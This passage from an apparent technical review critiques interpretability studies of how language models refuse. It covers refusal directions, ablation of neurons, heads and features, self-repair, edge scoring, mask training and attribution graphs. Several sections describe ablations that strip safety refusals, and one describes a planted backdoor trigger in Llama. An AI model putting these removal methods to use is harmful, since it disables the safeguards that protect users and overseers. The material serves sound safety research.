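They then trained several perpendicular vectors at once, so that every mixture of them with non-negative weights would control refusal. Such a set of mixtures is called a cone; in two dimensions, the cone of $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ is the upper right quarter of the plane. To test a cone, the researchers drew 256 directions from it and removed each in turn. They found working cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3 families. As the number of dimensions grew, more of the sampled directions had little effect, especially in smaller models.

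Perpendicular directions need not be independent, because later layers can mix them. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference in means, the activations' component along the difference in means shrank in later layers. They therefore set a stricter condition, called representational independence, which requires that removing either direction leave the activations' cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer. (Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors align, from 1 for the same direction to 0 for perpendicular ones.) Several directions met this condition and still reduced refusal more than random vectors did. Each new one was weaker than the last, but in Gemma 2 2B removing four of them together had more effect than removing the difference in means.

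Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that several independent mechanisms drive refusal. Their experiment does not establish this, because one mechanism can depend on several independent directions. Suppose a later part of the model adds the two entries of an activation, and the model refuses if the sum exceeds 4. The activation $(3, 2)$ leads to refusal. Setting either entry to zero prevents refusal, and neither entry affects the other, but both act through the same sum. The training method raises another doubt, which the researchers partly acknowledge. They generated the target responses by removing and adding the difference in means, so they were searching for other ways to reproduce that direction's effects.

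Joad and colleagues tested whether the refusal direction is unique by computing a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal, such as hate speech, requests for capabilities the model lacks, and incomplete questions. In Gemma-2-9B, most pairs of directions had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few were close to perpendicular. Yet steering along any of the 11 had nearly the same effect, increasing both refusal of harmful prompts and over-refusal. They call this a shared one-dimensional control knob. The directions differed in the form of refusal they produced, which might cite a policy, ask for missing context or deflect.

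Removing directions separated the refusal categories better than adding them did. Removing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals but left refusal at roughly 30 to 50% in the categories unrelated to safety, where the make-up of the test set had fixed the starting rate at 50%. Removing a direction built from a mixture of all 11 categories suppressed refusal broadly. A summary based only on adding directions would therefore have missed that the safety direction accounts for little of the other refusals.

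*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) more closely compared refusals given because the model can't know the answer with refusals given because the request is unsafe. Differences in topic and wording could have affected the distances that Joad and colleagues measured, so Son and colleagues wrote 213 sets of four matched prompts. One set might ask for the phone number of a fictional person and of a real private individual, with an answerable version of each question as a control. The two refusal directions had cosine similarities of 0.70 to 0.79 across six models at the layer where they were most similar.

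The overlap was asymmetric. Probes trained to separate unsafe requests from their controls were 81 to 86% accurate on the knowledge prompts, but probes trained on the knowledge prompts were only 58 to 63% accurate on the safety prompts, where guessing would give 50%. The component specific to each kind of refusal became prominent only in the last few layers. Son and colleagues propose a "commit-then-specify" process, in which a shared mechanism first commits the model to refusing and later layers supply the reason.

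Part of the asymmetry may have a simpler explanation. Many of the knowledge prompts refer to things that don't exist, so a probe could separate them from their controls by detecting unfamiliar names. Such a probe would be very accurate on its own kind of prompt, as these probes were (95 to 96%), but would transfer badly. The behavioural evidence is also limited to adding the directions, which raised refusal strongly in Llama and only slightly in Gemma. Son and colleagues did not remove the shared component to see whether both kinds of refusal stopped.

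Refusal may also be redundant across layers. In a 2026 replication on Llama-3.1-8B, removing each layer's own difference in means cut measured refusal of harmful requests to about 3%, and the result was the same when the experimenter skipped layer 12, the layer with the most effective direction. This doesn't show that layer 12 is unnecessary, because the residual stream carries forward whatever layer 12 writes, and removing a similar direction at layer 13 would take most of it out again. Testing layer 12's contribution would require blocking what that layer writes while leaving the other layers unchanged.

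### Whether the direction means "harmful"

Harm and refusal usually occur together in the prompts used to compute a refusal direction, as they did in Li and colleagues' probing study. To separate them, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, 2025) added harmful prompts that the model answered and harmless prompts that it refused. They recorded activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the template text that follows it.

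When the model answered a harmful prompt, its activations were closer to those for other harmful prompts at the end of the instruction, but closer to those for answered prompts at the end of the template. When it refused a harmless prompt, its activations were closer to those for harmless prompts at the end of the instruction and to those for refused prompts at the end of the template. This suggests that the activations reflect harmfulness at the earlier position and whether the model will refuse at the later one. Arditi and colleagues took their candidate directions from the template text, so by this account they found a direction for refusal rather than harmfulness.

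Steering a harmless prompt along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes the model refuse, so refusal alone can't distinguish them. Zhao, Huang and colleagues therefore appended a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

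The "Certainly" result is more convincing than the "No" result, because the same push produces a refusal without the question and an affirmative answer with it. A general tendency to decline can't explain both. A reader of the online post of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* objected that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may work shallowly, by directly eliciting words the model uses to refuse. If so, it might favour the word "No" whatever the activations represent about harm, and an unchanged answer would not show that the model's assessment of the prompt was unchanged.

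*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that in 71 of 75 training runs, the last token of the instruction explained how far an activation extended along the harmfulness direction. If harmful instructions in a dataset tend to end differently from harmless ones, for instance without a full stop, a difference in means taken at the last token will pick up the punctuation. The same flaw could produce the clustering that Zhao, Huang and colleagues saw, though it would not easily explain the switch from "No" to "Certainly". Giving both sets of prompts the same endings would rule this out.

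There may not be a single harmfulness direction either. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo*, an exploratory study of an open model, found that subcategories of harm have related directions that do not converge on a single direction. Zhao, Huang and colleagues found that harmfulness directions vary more between risk categories than refusal directions do.

### Fitting on one half and testing on the other

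*From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) studied a milder behaviour than refusal, using a design that would also work well for refusal. Llama-3.3-70B sometimes asked a clarifying question instead of answering an ordinary but sensitive request, such as "Comfort a friend whose father just passed away". A panel of language models put 42 of 100 such responses in a category called "derail", mainly for clarifying questions.

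Jalal-Kamali split the 100 prompts into halves, computed a difference in means at layer 40 of 80 from one half, and removed it at every layer while the model responded to the other half. Then the halves swapped roles, so no direction was ever tested on the prompts that produced it. Each prompt also went through the model unaltered and with a random direction removed. The table gives the number of derailed responses out of 50:

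| Intervention | First split | Second split |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 23 |
| Fitted direction removed | 9 | 5 |
| Random direction removed | 19 | 23 |

Removing the random direction changed the wording of 42 and 44 of the 50 responses but hardly affected how many derailed.

Jalal-Kamali ran the same prompts in every condition, so individual changes could also be counted. In the first split, removing the fitted direction stopped 14 responses from derailing and caused 2 others to derail. If removal had no systematic effect, changes in either direction would be equally likely, and an imbalance of at least 14 to 2 in either direction would occur about 0.4% of the time. In the second split, removal stopped 18 responses from derailing and caused none to derail.

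The directions from the two halves had a cosine similarity of 0.82. If two estimates of the same direction reach only 0.82, a similarity of 0.75 between the directions for two kinds of refusal is weak evidence that those directions differ. This baseline depends on the number of prompts, so each study needs to measure its own.

Adding the direction also worked, raising the derailed share from 40% with no steering to 60% at a strength of 6 and 86% at a strength of 12. The largest vector added was about as long as a typical activation at that layer, so its effect is weaker evidence about how the model normally operates than the removal results are.

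After the direction was removed, nine derailed responses remained in one split and five in the other. Jalal-Kamali concludes that the direction accounts for most but not all of the behaviour, and does not test why. An imprecise estimate could explain some of the remaining cases. If each half yields the true direction plus unrelated noise, a cosine similarity of 0.82 between the estimates implies that removing one of them leaves about $1 - 0.82 = 18\%$ of the signal along the true direction. That may be enough to derail responses to the prompts that most strongly invite a question. Other cases may depend on further directions, as Wollschläger and colleagues found for refusal. Fitting the direction on several hundred prompts would reduce the noise, and if derailed responses still remained, researchers could look for a second direction in those cases.

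## Switching off neurons, attention heads and learned features

Removing the refusal direction from the whole residual stream does not show which parts of the model added it. To find out, researchers switch off or replace individual neurons, attention heads or learned features and check whether the behaviour changes. Any large enough disturbance changes a model's output, so the strength of the evidence from these experiments depends on their controls.

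### Patching while the model writes

Ordinary patching measures the effect on the next token, but whether a response is safe depends on the whole text. Chen and colleagues therefore developed dynamic activation patching in 2024. It uses two versions of a model, one from before safety training and one from after:

1. Run the safety-trained version on the prompt and save the activations of the chosen neurons.
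2. Run the earlier version on the same prompt, replacing those neurons' activations with the saved ones.
3. Add the token that the patched model predicts to the end of the text.
4. Repeat with the longer text until the response is complete.

A separate model scored the responses, giving safer ones lower scores. On one set of harmful prompts, Llama-2 7B scored −2.4 before safety training and −11.8 after it. Patching 20,000 neurons, or 5.7% of the total, lowered the earlier version's score to −12.0. Chen and colleagues report that patching can recover over 90% of the safety performance. On these prompts, it closed 97% of the gap between the two versions of Mistral 7B, but 81% for Gemma 7B. Patching random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer had no effect.

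This is a lenient test of sufficiency, because the saved activations come from a model whose earlier layers have also had safety training. The activation of a neuron in layer 20 therefore reflects what those layers computed. The experiment shows that the chosen neurons carry information that makes responses safer, but the model may compute that information in earlier layers.

### Confirming neurons one at a time

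Li and colleagues used a probe to select candidate neurons in each of ten vision-language models, then patched them one at a time. They replaced each candidate's activation with its average on safe queries, to imitate a safe prompt at that neuron alone. They measured the neuron's effect as the average drop, over 250 harmful queries, in the probability that the model would begin with the first word of a stock refusal.

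They did the same to 300 control neurons from outside the candidate pool, spread across the layers in the same proportions as the candidates. Suppose patching a control neuron lowers the refusal probability by 0.001 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.002. A candidate that lowers it by 0.009 is four standard deviations above the control average. The researchers converted this distance into a p-value, the probability that patching an ordinary neuron would lower the refusal probability by at least as much.

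With a cut-off of 0.05, about 50 in every 1,000 ordinary neurons would pass by chance. Li and colleagues therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false discoveries among the accepted neurons to 5%. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$th value is at most $0.05k/m$, and accepts the first $k$. For the p-values 0.001, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.2, the thresholds are 0.0125, 0.025, 0.0375 and 0.05, so the first three pass. The p-values are calculated as if the control effects follow a normal distribution. If a few ordinary neurons have unusually large effects, the procedure will accept more false discoveries.

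To look for backups, the researchers held the confirmed neurons at their safe averages, trained new probes on the altered model and searched again, for three rounds in total. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they confirmed 76, 22 and 7 neurons in the successive rounds. Across the ten models, the first round produced only 38 to 78% of the final list. Some of the neurons found later are probably backups, but others may have been missed in the first round because the testing budget was fixed. Identifying a backup requires measuring the same neuron's effect before and after disabling the others.

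Ablating all the confirmed neurons together lowered refusal by 9 to 33 percentage points on held-out prompts from the same datasets, and by 2 to 21 points on a different dataset. On direct harmful requests from a third benchmark, the drop averaged 43 points and ranged from 8 in Qwen3.5-9B to 87 in Qwen3-VL-2B. The same search with harmful images and a neutral question found at most nine neurons per model, and ablating those had no consistent effect on refusal of new images.

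### Testing the scores themselves

Li and colleagues used scores to choose which neurons to test. Eswar and colleagues tested the scores themselves by zeroing the 30% of weight-matrix rows that each score ranked lowest and, separately, the 30% it ranked highest. If a score is good, zeroing the lowest-ranked rows should do little damage and zeroing the highest-ranked rows should do a lot.

In Llama-3.1-8B, zeroing the rows that integrated gradients ranked highest raised perplexity to 1.4 million, while zeroing the lowest-ranked rows raised it to just under 100. With layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces credit for an output backwards through the layers, perplexity was 8.3 million for the highest-ranked rows and 830 for the lowest. Zeroing the rows with the largest average activations gave a perplexity of 930,000, but zeroing those with the smallest also broke the model.

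When they zeroed rows that favour compliance, they also ran a control that zeroed random rows, with the same number in each layer as the real selection. These are the refusal rates for harmful prompts in Llama-3.1-8B when relevance propagation chose the rows:

| Topic | Selected rows zeroed | Random rows zeroed |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | 81% | 27% |
| Crime | 93% | 26% |
| Adult content | 50% | 4% |
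| Medical | 77% | 0.3% |
| Legal | 56% | 0.5% |

Since the random rows came from the same layers, the choice of layers can't explain the difference. The medical and legal results are less useful than they look, because they required zeroing 10% of all rows, after which the model could no longer solve school mathematics problems. Zeroing the selected rows also made the model refuse more in general. On harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, the refusal rate rose from 30% to between 57% and 88%.

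Attribution scores can therefore find rows that matter. But the rows in this experiment suppress refusal, so a circuit summary could not list them as the parts that produce it. Eswar and colleagues also state that they did not test necessity, which they would have to do before claiming to have found the mechanism.

### Attention heads and whole blocks

Yu and colleagues describe Ships, a score for attention heads that Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2024. It averages the drop in refusal probability when a head is ablated, counting any rise as zero. If ablating a head lowers the probability by 0.1 on half the prompts and raises it by 0.1 on the rest, the average effect is zero but the Ships score is 0.05. Even random fluctuations therefore produce positive scores, so a head's score means little until researchers compare it with the scores of ordinary heads.

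The effect also depends on the strength of the intervention. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026), completely ablating certain heads made models comply with jailbreaks much less often, while multiplying the same heads' outputs by 0.5, 1.5 or 2 had weak and inconsistent effects. One possible reason is that compliance has a threshold, and halving a head's output may not be enough to cross it.

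A random control can also set the baseline too low. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) reports that zeroing "detection heads" and "safety neurons" reduced the output of later refusal heads far more than zeroing equal numbers of random parts did, averaged over ten draws. But the random parts came from anywhere in the rest of the network, and any that lay after the refusal heads could not have affected them, which pulls the baseline towards zero. Chen and colleagues and Eswar and colleagues avoided this problem by drawing random parts from the same layers as the parts being tested.

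Another useful control is to intervene on everything outside the selected set. Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (*Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, 2026) removed the refusal direction from the outputs of individual attention and MLP blocks instead of from the residual stream. In four models, intervening on a selected 28 to 48% of the earlier blocks had 88 to 101% of the effect of removing the direction from the stream. When they intervened only on the remaining blocks, harmful answers were rare in Gemma 2 2B (1.6%) and Phi-4 Mini (3.3%), but reached 17.8% in Mistral Small and 34.6% in Qwen3-4B. Blocks outside the selected set therefore also contribute to refusal in the last two models, and a summary that listed only the selected blocks would be incomplete.

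### Learned features that are silent at first

Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (*Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, 2025; AAAI 2026) searched for learned features behind refusal in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each harmful prompt, they took the sparse autoencoder features whose output vectors best matched the refusal direction and discarded those that had little effect on the probability that the response would begin with "I". Ablating the remaining features produced harmful answers to 33% of 861 prompts in Gemma and 70% in Llama. Ablating equal numbers of random active features produced harmful answers to five prompts in Gemma and none in Llama.

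The comparison with random features shows that the number of features ablated does not explain the effect. But the random features were not chosen to resemble the refusal direction, and ablating many features that do resemble it removes much of the direction itself. The result may largely repeat Arditi and colleagues' finding, without showing that these particular features matter.

Many of the features on the final lists had zero activation on the prompts in question (77 of 110 in Llama and 1,656 of 2,538 in Gemma). When Prakash and colleagues left these features out of the ablation, the number of successful prompts fell from about 600 to 372 in Llama and from about 280 to 103 in Gemma, even though setting an inactive feature to zero should do nothing. Their explanation is that ablating the active features switches on inactive ones, which restore the refusal.

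They checked this by ablating only the active features, and 74% of the silent ones in Llama switched on. But about 97% of those did so at the marker that begins every text. The model processes that marker before it reads the request, so an activation there can only reflect how the ablation disturbed the model, not what the user asked. However, when the researchers forced the features on at that marker, Gemma declined to answer a question about meditation, saying it was illegal. The features may therefore contribute to refusal, but they aren't detectors of harm that take over when others fail.

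Conversely, a feature can be active during almost every refusal without causing any. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), one feature of Qwen3-1.7B was active on 97% of refusals and was associated with words of apology. Steering along it produced no apologetic openings, even at strengths where steering along another feature had reached its full effect.

### Self-repair

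When researchers ablate one part of a model, other parts often change in ways that preserve the output. This is called self-repair, and it can make an important part look unimportant.

The best-studied case is in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses the prompt "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary". The correct name's logit is 2.57 higher than the wrong name's, and three attention heads provide much of the output that favours the correct name. Ablating all three changes this margin by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensate. Ablating the three together with the eight does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

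To find such backups, Gong and colleagues measure each head's ablation effect twice, once in the intact model and once with the three main heads ablated, and rank heads by how much the effect grows. A head whose effect rises from 0.01 to 0.5 is probably a backup, while a head with an effect of 0.5 both times is important but not a backup. This ranking placed a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score computed from the intact model alone. The ranking succeeded only about 40% of the time when the researchers instead ablated other trios of heads that did similar damage, so general damage does not explain the result.

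Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing switches on. On their account, a later part can oppose an earlier one all along, and ablation merely ends the opposition. They describe the later part's contribution to an answer as

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the earlier part's signal: 1 in the intact model, 0 when the signal is gone and −1 when it is reversed. If the part's own contribution is 4 and $\gamma$ is −4, the total is 0 in the intact model, so the part looks dormant. Without the earlier signal the total is 4, and the part looks like a backup that has just woken up.

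Intermediate strengths can distinguish the two accounts. At $\lambda = 0.5$ this part would contribute 2, whereas a part that switches on would contribute nothing until the signal had weakened past some point. Ahmad and colleagues tested this on true-or-false judgements in four models. For 68 of the 81 neurons and other small units that could respond, the contribution changed roughly linearly with $\lambda$, and 52 of those 68 opposed the earlier signal. The same held for seven of ten heads in GPT-2 Small.

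The formula also shows how much ordinary ablations differ in strength. The invented neuron from the first section has an activation of 6 on harmful prompts and 2 on harmless ones. On a harmful prompt, setting it to the average of 4 gives $\lambda = 0$, and patching in the harmless value of 2 gives $\lambda = -1$. Zeroing it gives $\lambda = -2$, which is outside the range where Ahmad and colleagues found that the straight line holds.

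Both processes may occur in one model. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports an experiment that ablated ten heads in Pythia-410M one after another. The backup heads responded more strongly, while other heads that had been suppressing the same output gradually stopped. None of these three studies concerned refusal, but they give reason to doubt that a head plays no part in refusal just because ablating it alone changed little.

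### Changing the wording of a refusal

A large effect may reflect a change in how a model words its refusals rather than in whether it refuses. To check this, Li and colleagues divided the change in refusal measured by a judge model by the change measured by phrase matching. The ratio ranged from 0.09 to 1.88 across their ten models. At 0.09, ablation removes the stock phrases, but the judge still counts nearly all the responses as refusals.

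In *Perturbation Probing*, Liu, Li and Wu (2026) ran harmful prompts with and without misspellings in the key words. They scored each MLP neuron by multiplying the change in its activation by how strongly its output vector favours refusing words over agreeing ones. The same calculation separated the invented neurons A and B earlier, but with harmless prompts instead of misspelt ones. They then ablated the top 50 of Qwen3-4B's 350,208 MLP neurons. On 200 new prompts, this reduced the gap between the logits of refusing and agreeing words by 57%. Ablating 50 random neurons from the same layers changed the gap by 0.2%.

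The ablation changed the format of 80% of responses to 520 harmful prompts. In 296 cases, a stock refusal became a warning that the request was illegal or unethical. Another 96 responses became hedged or unclear. Only three gave harmful help, all with disclaimers.

Liu and colleagues also report that the same ablation "flips" 12 of 14 refused prompts to compliance. They tested the same prompts they had used to find the neurons, and cut responses off after 60 tokens. The 12 probably include responses that give a warning but don't open with a refusal. The larger test counted warnings separately, so it is better evidence of what the model does.

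*Introducing a New Angle on LLM Safety*, a post by Unit 42, the security research group at Liu and colleagues' employer, Palo Alto Networks, gives the 80% figure but not the three in 520. It describes refusal as a "thin template layer" that an attacker could disable. Readers could easily conclude that the model helps with harmful requests once the 50 neurons are removed, which is nearly the opposite of what the paper found. The result also varies by model. In Gemma-2-9B, ablation had no effect however many neurons the researchers chose. Some small parts of a model do affect compliance, however. Liu and colleagues cite a study of Llama-2 in which ablating a single attention head raised the success rate of harmful requests from 4% to 64%.

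### All 4,096 subsets of twelve neurons

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) studied groups of neurons small enough to test every combination. A group of 12 has $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ subsets.

In the first task, Qwen3-0.6B chose between two cities, such as Paris and Stockholm, as the capital of a country. Zeroing 12 selected neurons cut the margin between the right and wrong answers by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The effects of individual neurons added up almost perfectly and carried over to rephrased questions. On ten new questions, zeroing the same 12 neurons cut the margin by 24%. By the usual standards, these neurons belong to a circuit for recalling capitals.

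Yavuz then replaced the neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions, and the margin hardly changed. The activations were nearly the same on every question, typically differing by 0.12 from an average with a magnitude of about 2.5. These neurons supply a constant that the answer depends on, like the invented neuron C, which had an activation of 5 on every prompt, and there is no sign that they carry information about Paris.

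A random-neuron control can't show whether the selected neurons carry information about harm or just supply a constant, because any neuron with a large constant output can matter more than ordinary ones. For refusal, a better control would replace the neurons' activations on a harmful prompt with their values from a different harmful prompt, and then with values from a harmless one. If the neurons carry information about harm, refusal should survive the first replacement and weaken under the second. If only zeroing stops the refusal, they probably supply a constant. In a related test, Liu and colleagues copied their 50 neurons' values from harmful prompts into six benign ones, and the model refused all six, which a constant could not cause.

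Yavuz's second task used two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The answer is Scar, and the intermediate answer is Simba. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their values with those from a simpler question, in this case "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" This made the model prefer the intermediate answer for 10 of 11 questions in Qwen3-1.7B, 10 of 11 in Llama-3.2-1B and 8 of 10 in Gemma-3-1B, while doing the same with random neurons never did.

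Flipping an answer rarely required the whole group. For the Lion King question, the smallest subset that flipped the answer had four neurons in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma. For some questions whose answers the full group could flip, either of two subsets with no neurons in common could also flip the answer. This was true of 3 of 10 such questions in Qwen, 7 of 10 in Llama and 7 of 8 in Gemma.

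Non-overlapping subsets of neurons that each flip an answer may not be separate mechanisms. Suppose switching off each of the 12 neurons lowers the margin by 1. If the margin is 3.5, any four neurons flip the answer, so the group contains three non-overlapping sets. If the margin is 8.5, flipping the answer takes nine neurons, and any two sets of nine share at least six. The neurons work the same way in both cases; only the model's initial confidence differs. Yavuz's results are consistent with this explanation. Non-overlapping subsets existed for 13 of 15 questions with a margin below 4, but for only 4 of 13 with a larger margin. However, Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results.

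These were small models answering factual questions, but the same arithmetic applies to refusal. If a model only just refuses a request, switching off any one of many different groups of neurons could make it answer, so finding one such group tells us little about how the refusal works. Researchers who report such a group should also report how strongly the model favoured refusing before they intervened.

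## Joining separate parts into one circuit

Ablation can identify neurons, heads or features that each matter for refusal, but a circuit also needs the connections between them, as Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. Suppose ablating neuron A lowers the refusal margin by 2, and so does ablating neuron B in a later layer. Ablating both lowers the margin by 2 if A acts only through B, and by 4 if they act independently. The individual scores are the same in both cases. The order of the layers rules out B influencing A, but it doesn't show that B uses A's output.

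Researchers have three main ways to turn a list of parts into a circuit. They can score the edges between parts, train a mask that removes as many parts as possible, or rewrite the model's computation in terms of learned features and trace how one feature affects another.

### Scoring edges

Because the residual stream is a sum, path patching can change what one part contributes to a single later part while all the others receive the original contribution. For an edge from part $u$ to part $v$, the score is the resulting change in some measure $m$, such as the refusal margin:

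$$\text{score}(u \to v) = m(\text{harmless run, with } u\text{'s harmful value as input to } v) - m(\text{harmless run})$$

An invented model has two parts. Part A outputs 0 on a harmless prompt and 2 on a matched harmful one. Part B takes A as input and outputs $A - 1$, or 0 if that is negative. The refusal margin is $0.5A + 3B$, which is 0 on the harmless prompt and 4 on the harmful one.

This model has three edges: A to the margin, A to B, and B to the margin. Patching A's harmful value only into the margin raises the margin by 1. Patching it only into B makes B output 1, which raises the margin by 3. Patching B's output also raises the margin by 3. The scores add up to 7 although the total difference is 4, because the edges into and out of B carry the same signal and its effect is counted twice. Edge scores can therefore rank connections, but they don't measure how much of the behaviour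 each connection accounts for.

Exact path patching needs a separate run for every edge. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, count 124,441 edges in Llama 3.2 3B from layer 12 onward. Researchers therefore usually estimate the scores from gradients. One backward pass through the model gives the slope of $m$ with respect to every part's input, and the estimate for each edge is the difference in $u$'s output times that slope:

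$$\text{score}(u \to v) \approx (u_{\text{harmful}} - u_{\text{harmless}}) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial v}$$

In the invented model, this fails for the edge from A to B. B outputs nothing until A exceeds 1, so in the harmless run the slope is 0 and the estimate is $2 \times 0 = 0$. Integrated gradients, which Eswar and colleagues used to score rows of weights, fixes this by averaging the slope over several points between the two runs. With A at 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75, the slopes are 0, 0, 3 and 3. Their average is 1.5, which gives the correct score of $2 \times 1.5 = 3$.

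| Edge | Path patching | Slope in harmless run only | Slope averaged over four points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to margin | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A to B | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| B to margin | 3 | 3 | 3 |

To build a circuit, researchers keep the highest-scoring edges and discard any that don't lie on a complete route to the output. In this example, keeping two edges leaves the chain from A through B. That chain carries 3 of the 4 points, so its faithfulness is 75%.

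Real circuits are much larger. Arora and colleagues tested edge scores on subject–verb agreement, where a model must continue "The parents" with "are" rather than "is". Their best method reached just over 80% faithfulness with about 100,000 edges between neurons. When they chose neurons and kept all the connections among them, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness. A few sentences can perhaps describe 200 neurons in groups, but any summary of the connections must omit most of them.

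### Training a mask

Scoring edges one at a time can miss parts that matter only in combination, such as backups. SafeSeek, the method of Yu and colleagues, selects all the parts together. It multiplies the output of each head or neuron $u$ by a mask $m_u$, where 1 keeps the part and 0 removes it, and trains the masks to minimise

$$D_{\text{KL}}\left(p_{\text{full}} \,\|\, p_{\text{masked}}\right) + \lambda \sum_u m_u$$

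The first term measures how far the masked model's output probabilities are from the full model's, and the second counts the parts kept. If $\lambda$ is 0.01, a part is worth keeping only if removing it would raise the first term by more than 0.01. Gradient descent can't adjust a strict on–off switch, so SafeSeek stores a continuous value for each mask, rounds it to 0 or 1 when the model runs, and computes gradients as if the rounding had not happened.

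For safety behaviour, Yu and colleagues train two masks at once. One selects a small circuit that should produce the behaviour by itself. The other keeps nearly all of the model, which should then no longer show the behaviour.

They first tried this on a backdoor, a hidden response to a trigger, which they planted by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse any request that began with a certain nonsense phrase. Removing 0.42% of the model's neurons (here including units inside attention layers) cut the trigger's success rate from 100% to 0% on the kind of prompts used in training, and to 0.4% on a different dataset. Scores on general benchmarks fell by less than two points.

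They then searched the original model for the parts behind its ordinary safety behaviour. Removing 3.03% of heads and 0.79% of MLP neurons raised the share of harmful requests it answered from 0.8% to 96.9%. On AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for AI agents, the share rose from 7.9% to 81.5%.

Yu and colleagues report that the model kept 92.1% of its general capabilities. That figure matches the ratio of its scores on the MMLU exam alone, which fell from 69.7% to 64.2%. Guessing on MMLU's four-option questions would score 25%, so the model kept about 88% of its margin over guessing. It lost less on tests of school mathematics and common sense.

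### Whether safety and utility have separate parts

Yu and colleagues conclude from these results that safety circuits are structurally distinct from the parts behind general abilities, and even "orthogonal" to them. The ablations do show that removing a small set of parts destroys most of the safety behaviour and harms other abilities much less. The stronger conclusion, that the circuits are structurally distinct or orthogonal, has several problems.

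The training objective penalises overlap between the two masks, so the method looks for the cleanest split available, and finding one is little evidence of whether the model normally divides its work that way. The split is also not unique. Removing 0.32% of neurons and no whole heads raised the rate of harmful answers to 96.1%, with the same MMLU score as before.

Yu and colleagues found one set of parts to be necessary and a different set to be sufficient, but they use the same name for both. The set they removed to test necessity contains 3.03% of heads and 0.79% of neurons, while the safety circuit they ran by itself to test sufficiency contains 0.32% of heads and 1.38% of neurons.

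In the backdoor experiment, the sizes contradict the claim of separation. The circuit that produces the backdoor by itself contains 1.7% of Llama's neurons, but the cleaned model lacks only 0.42%, so at least three quarters of the circuit must still be in the cleaned model. Yu and colleagues report an overlap of 1.7% of all neurons, which means that nearly the whole circuit is there. This percentage is small only because the circuit is small, but they interpret it as minimal overlap.

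The evidence that the safety circuit is sufficient is weak too. Run alone, it gave harmful answers to 0% of requests, which Yu and colleagues treat as near-perfect refusal. But a model with about 99% of its parts removed may produce only gibberish, which would also score 0%. They give this explanation for a 0% result in another experiment, where the model's mathematics score also fell to zero. The backdoor circuit passed a harder test, since it had to produce the planted refusal when the trigger was present and not otherwise.

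### Attribution graphs

A mask selects parts but doesn't show what they do. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) instead builds circuits from learned features. These features come from an auxiliary network called a cross-layer transcoder. Each one reads the residual stream at one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones.

Replacing the real MLP outputs with these predictions gives a replacement model. When Ameisen and colleagues did this with their largest transcoder for a small 18-layer model, the replacement model predicted the same next token as the original on only half of their test prompts, which excluded easy ones. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* distinguishes this full replacement from a local one, which adds the transcoder's errors back so that the MLP outputs match the original model's exactly.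 Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt and freeze the attention patterns (how much each position draws on every other) and the rescaling factors at their values on that prompt.

With those frozen, each feature's input is the sum of contributions from earlier features, the prompt's tokens and the error terms. Feature $s$ contributes its activation times a fixed weight, $a_s w_{s \to t}$, to feature $t$. For example, a "weapon request" feature with activation 4 and weight 0.5 would contribute 2 to a "harmful request" feature. If a feature for chat conversations contributed 0.6 and an error term 0.4, the total input would be 3. These contributions are the edges of an attribution graph.

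A short prompt can produce millions of edges. Pruning typically removes 90% of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour the graph explains, but hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges can remain. Researchers then group features with similar roles into supernodes. In one graph, three features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts, but only its first letter, D, mattered, so Ameisen and colleagues merged them. They grouped features by hand because none of the automatic methods they tried was good enough. A supernode diagram is therefore already partly a summary, and its accuracy depends on the researchers' choices as well as on the transcoder.

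In 2025 Anthropic's researchers used the method to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses a direct question about making a bomb. They traced backwards from "I", the word that usually begins its refusals. In the graph, "bomb" activates features for bombs and weapons. These features and the word "make" activate features for making a bomb, which activate features for requests about dangerous weapons. These and features for conversations with a user then activate "harmful request" and refusal features, which raise the probability of "I".

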